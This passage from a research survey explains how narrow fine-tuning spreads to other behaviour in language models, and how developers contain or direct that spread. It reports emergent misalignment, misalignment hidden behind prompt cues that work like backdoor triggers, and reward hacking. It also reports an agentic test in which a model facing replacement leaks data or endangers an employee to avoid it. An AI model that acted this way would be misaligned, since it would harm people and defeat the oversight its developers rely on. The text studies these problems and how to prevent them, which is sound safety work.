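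The feature that matters can also be as trivial as the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to answer length. When they evened out the lengths and kept the content the same, the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. A forecast that worked on one dataset may therefore fail on another that looks the same to its developer, so it helps to match answer lengths before comparing datasets.

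### From one rate to another

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* describes a more regular pattern, although it becomes useful only after some training. The researchers taught five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, such as medicine, then measured how often they did the same on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed nearly the same line in all five models:

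Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate should rise to 54%.

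The researchers tested the line by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. It typically explained 94% of the variation in the new rates for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Some models departed from the pattern. When the researchers trained models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

A developer can fit the line only after training several models and testing them on both subjects. Applying it to a new model requires that model's rate on the trained subject, and by then the developer could test the new subject as well. The line is more useful for planning. A company that regularly trains models on medical data could estimate how much unsafe advice to expect on repairs if a given share of the medical answers turned out to be unsafe. However, the study covers only the same behaviour on different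 subjects, so it doesn't show whether a similar line connects two different traits, such as cooperation and compliance with harmful requests.

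## Can a value change be kept to its target, or made to spread as intended?

Developers can greatly reduce unwanted spread, but what remains often shows up when a prompt resembles the training data. They have also made some values carry over to situations very different from the training examples, though similar attempts have failed. Most tests of containment use emergent misalignment, where the unwanted spread is large and easy to recognize.

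### Insecure code and recorder solos

Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts hinted at coding.

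Harmless preferences can have a similar effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The model also gave some misaligned answers, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. A developer who changes a model's taste in music therefore has to test its behavior beyond questions of taste.

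### Why a narrow change is harder

Soligo et al. trained models to misbehave on one subject only. To keep the change narrow, they added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

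loss = error on the training answers + λ × D_KL(trained model, original model)

where a larger λ makes the penalty stricter. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo et al. found that the broad solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. After only a little more training without the penalty, the misalignment spread.

An example with invented numbers shows why a narrow change can require a larger change to the weights than a broad one. Suppose bad medical advice has the features (2, 1), where the first is general harmfulness and the second is medicine, and harmful answers on other subjects have the features (2, 0). The smallest weight change that raises bad medical advice by 1 is (0.4, 0.2), which has a length of 0.45 and also raises harmful answers on other subjects by 0.8. The only change that raises bad medical advice by 1 without affecting the other subjects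 is (0, 1), which is 2.2 times as long. The lower bound for edits with a protected key gives the same factor. Without the penalty, any further push towards bad medical advice moves the weights in the broad direction again.

### Limiting all change

A developer can penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour without knowing where a preference might spread, but the penalty may also block the intended change. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, it prevented broad misalignment but stopped models from learning the narrow behaviour. It also hindered learning on an artificial arithmetic task, because the right answers differed so much from the original model's. The researchers calculated the penalty on the training examples, where it works directly against the intended change.

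Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, calculated the penalty on unrelated prompts instead. They compared several methods on nine datasets that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as speaking French and emergent misalignment. The penalty did worst overall among the established methods. But a method could score well only if the wanted trait spread to new conversations, so a method that limits all spread was unlikely to do well. Riché and colleagues defend this design by arguing that developers rarely want to limit all generalization. A developer who wants a model to favour cycling and nothing else is an exception, and the penalty may suit that case better than its ranking suggests.

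Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing ordinary chat examples into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. This requires a few deliberately misaligned models for comparison, so the developer has to know what kind of bad behaviour to expect, but not which subjects it will involve.

### Removing a concept during training

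*Concept ablation fine-tuning* leaves the data alone and blocks chosen concepts inside the model. Researchers first look for directions in the model's internal activity that represent unwanted concepts. In the insecure-code experiment, some of these directions were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. During fine-tuning, the researchers remove the part of the activity h that lies along each direction v, a vector of length 1:

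h′ = h − (h · v) v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Training can no longer use that direction, so it has to fit the examples another way. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports a roughly tenfold drop in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task.

The developer has to know which concepts to remove, but not which questions they would affect. Finding the directions takes a lot of manual work. Closely related concepts can also be hard to separate, which could be a serious problem for someone who wants a model to like bicycles without liking everything that has low emissions. In Riché and colleagues' comparison, the method was less successful, on average, than inoculation prompting at keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones.

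### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting involves adding a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removing it after training. It needs no access to the model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, the model later answered in Spanish but not in all capitals.

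The instruction makes Spanish likely before training starts. This shrinks the gap between the model's probabilities and the training answers (the factor G in the formula for a single training step), so training has less to change. The instruction doesn't make capitals likely, so the model still has to learn those.

Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code or unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviours. A similar instruction about writing code, which did not mention errors or malice, had no such effect. Kaczér and colleagues got less favourable results with nearly the same malicious instruction. It also partly suppressed the narrow behaviour, and it worked less well in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion.

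Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on more ordinary flaws in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. The test data reversed this pattern. An instruction that described the pattern during training recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

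Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the model before training and picking the one that best produces the unwanted trait. In four of five cases, how well an instruction produced the trait correlated with how well it worked in training (0.57 to 0.90). The fifth case used a pretrained model that did not follow the instructions at all. Small wording changes also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence starting with "Respond".

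The developer therefore has to name the unwanted trait before training, although a general description may cover many subjects. If the aim is to make a model like cycling, the instruction might be "You favour anything with low emissions". But that instruction would also make praise of cycling likely, so the model might not learn to like cycling either.

Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapters don't need a prompt that works. An adapter is a small set of extra weights. The researchers train one to produce the unwanted trait, hold it fixed while a second adapter learns from the real data, and then discard the first. In one test, they trained models on French answers written in a cipher. The models learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers contained no unencoded French. Inoculation adapters had the best average results across the nine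 datasets, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

### Spread that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that several of these methods can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

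Mixing insecure code with ordinary chats had a similar result. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 22% of the time when prompted to answer in a Python template. Training on 10,000 benign examples after the insecure code worked better, though 0.41% of answers with the template were still misaligned.

The triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data included 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on it identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same answer format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs when the test omitted the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included it. The opposite instruction,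 "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases.

This suggests that the model learned to connect the behaviour with words in the prompt, as the piggyback hypothesis predicts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) offers further evidence from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable kept misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. The researchers also used synthetic documents to teach a model that hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this claim even in debates, but the documents did not prevent misalignment. If inoculation worked only by making hacking a poor sign of bad character, the documents should have helped too. However, the belief may have been too superficial to affect training.

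*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produced internal activity similar to that in training. Similarity of internal activity predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning, although the study covered only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in that setting. In their own tests with GPT-4.1, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when the model trained on its own answers instead of another model's. Similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment.

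### Making a value carry over

Midtraining may help when a developer does want a value to spread. Li and colleagues, who used it in the cheese experiment, also used it to reduce harmful behaviour by agents. In their test, a model managing a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement.

The midtraining documents discussed why fear of shutdown can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data then showed the intended values in simple conversations with a single question and answer. Li and colleagues report these rates of harmful behaviour:

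| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no midtraining | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. But with much more fine-tuning data that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without midtraining. The documents also addressed the same motives the test was designed to provoke. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a value can spread from conversations to actions, but weaker evidence about whether it would affect other kinds of misconduct.

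Explanations helped the models apply rules correctly. With documents that only stated rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reported much less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose a bad one. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but scored about the same on most chat tests. Their average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither set of documents.

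On one chat benchmark, the model trained on documents with bad examples behaved better than the one trained on documents with good examples, and both behaved better than the model trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model. If so, much of the change was drift, because it did not depend on which values the documents showed.

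A team at Google DeepMind had more success with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers midtrained the model on documents they wrote about a Gemini with the desired traits, then fine-tuned it on chats that demonstrated those traits. Fine-tuning improved the results on all four safety tests, including one in which another model plays a therapy client with escalating delusions. Midtraining improved the results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. But the team spent many weeks without a positive result, and early attempts often damaged the model's abilities.

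A trained behavior can also spread too far. The team generated many examples of the model asking for clarification when a request was vague. After training on them, the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the data contained too few cases where the model should simply answer. A developer who wants a value to spread therefore also needs examples of cases where it should not apply.

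### Why the midtraining results differ

The results most likely differ because of the training that came after the documents. Li et al. and the Gemini team next trained on chats that demonstrated the same values, while OpenAI trained on reasoning tasks and deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't show that midtraining fails when later training supports it.

Baines and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in their invented trading world. Their documents covered seven rules, but their fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents also lacked demonstrations of those two rules. In a separate test, fine-tuning on half the rules of an invented programming language reduced the model's use of the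 other half.

Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect. When the training examples were consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit, charter documents raised a Gemma model's rate of following the charter by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In another version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the more profitable option.

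The documents also differed, since OpenAI's described AIs in fictional scenarios and the Gemini documents described Gemini itself. If a model learns more from characters that resemble it, as the story experiments suggest, documents about the model itself should work better. Repeating OpenAI's experiment with a stage of value-based chats, and with documents about the model itself in one version, would help separate these explanations.

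### What to test after a narrow change

A developer who has trained a model to favour cycling could start with the following tests:

| What to test | Examples | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Similar things | Scooters, motorcycles | The preference spreads by similarity |
| Things that share the reason given in training | Home insulation | The model has learned to value low emissions |
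| Opinions common among people who praise cycling | Housing policy, taxes | The model has taken on a persona |
| Rivals | Driving | The model has learned to dislike alternatives |
| General traits | Honesty, compliance with harmful requests, care for the user | Training has weakened earlier values |
| Controls | Jazz, chess, wallpaper | Drift |

The developer should use several controls, including some the model initially liked and some it disliked, and should also run every test on a copy of the model trained on neutral data.

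The model's internal activity can help developers choose the prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close the original model's internal activity on 822 prompts was to its activity on the training data. The closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model. Still, a developer could use this measure to find risky prompts that look unrelated to cycling.

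Some tests should also copy superficial features of the training data, such as its opening instructions and answer format, while asking about something else. Others should use longer conversations and real tasks. The Gemini team points out that a single question can't show whether a model abandons its position when the user pushes back.

Any of the changes in the table could produce a high score on cycling questions. A model could pass the other tests and still have rare side effects. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned responses at a rate of 0.41% after benign training. At that rate, a developer would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and every prompt would have to contain the right cue.
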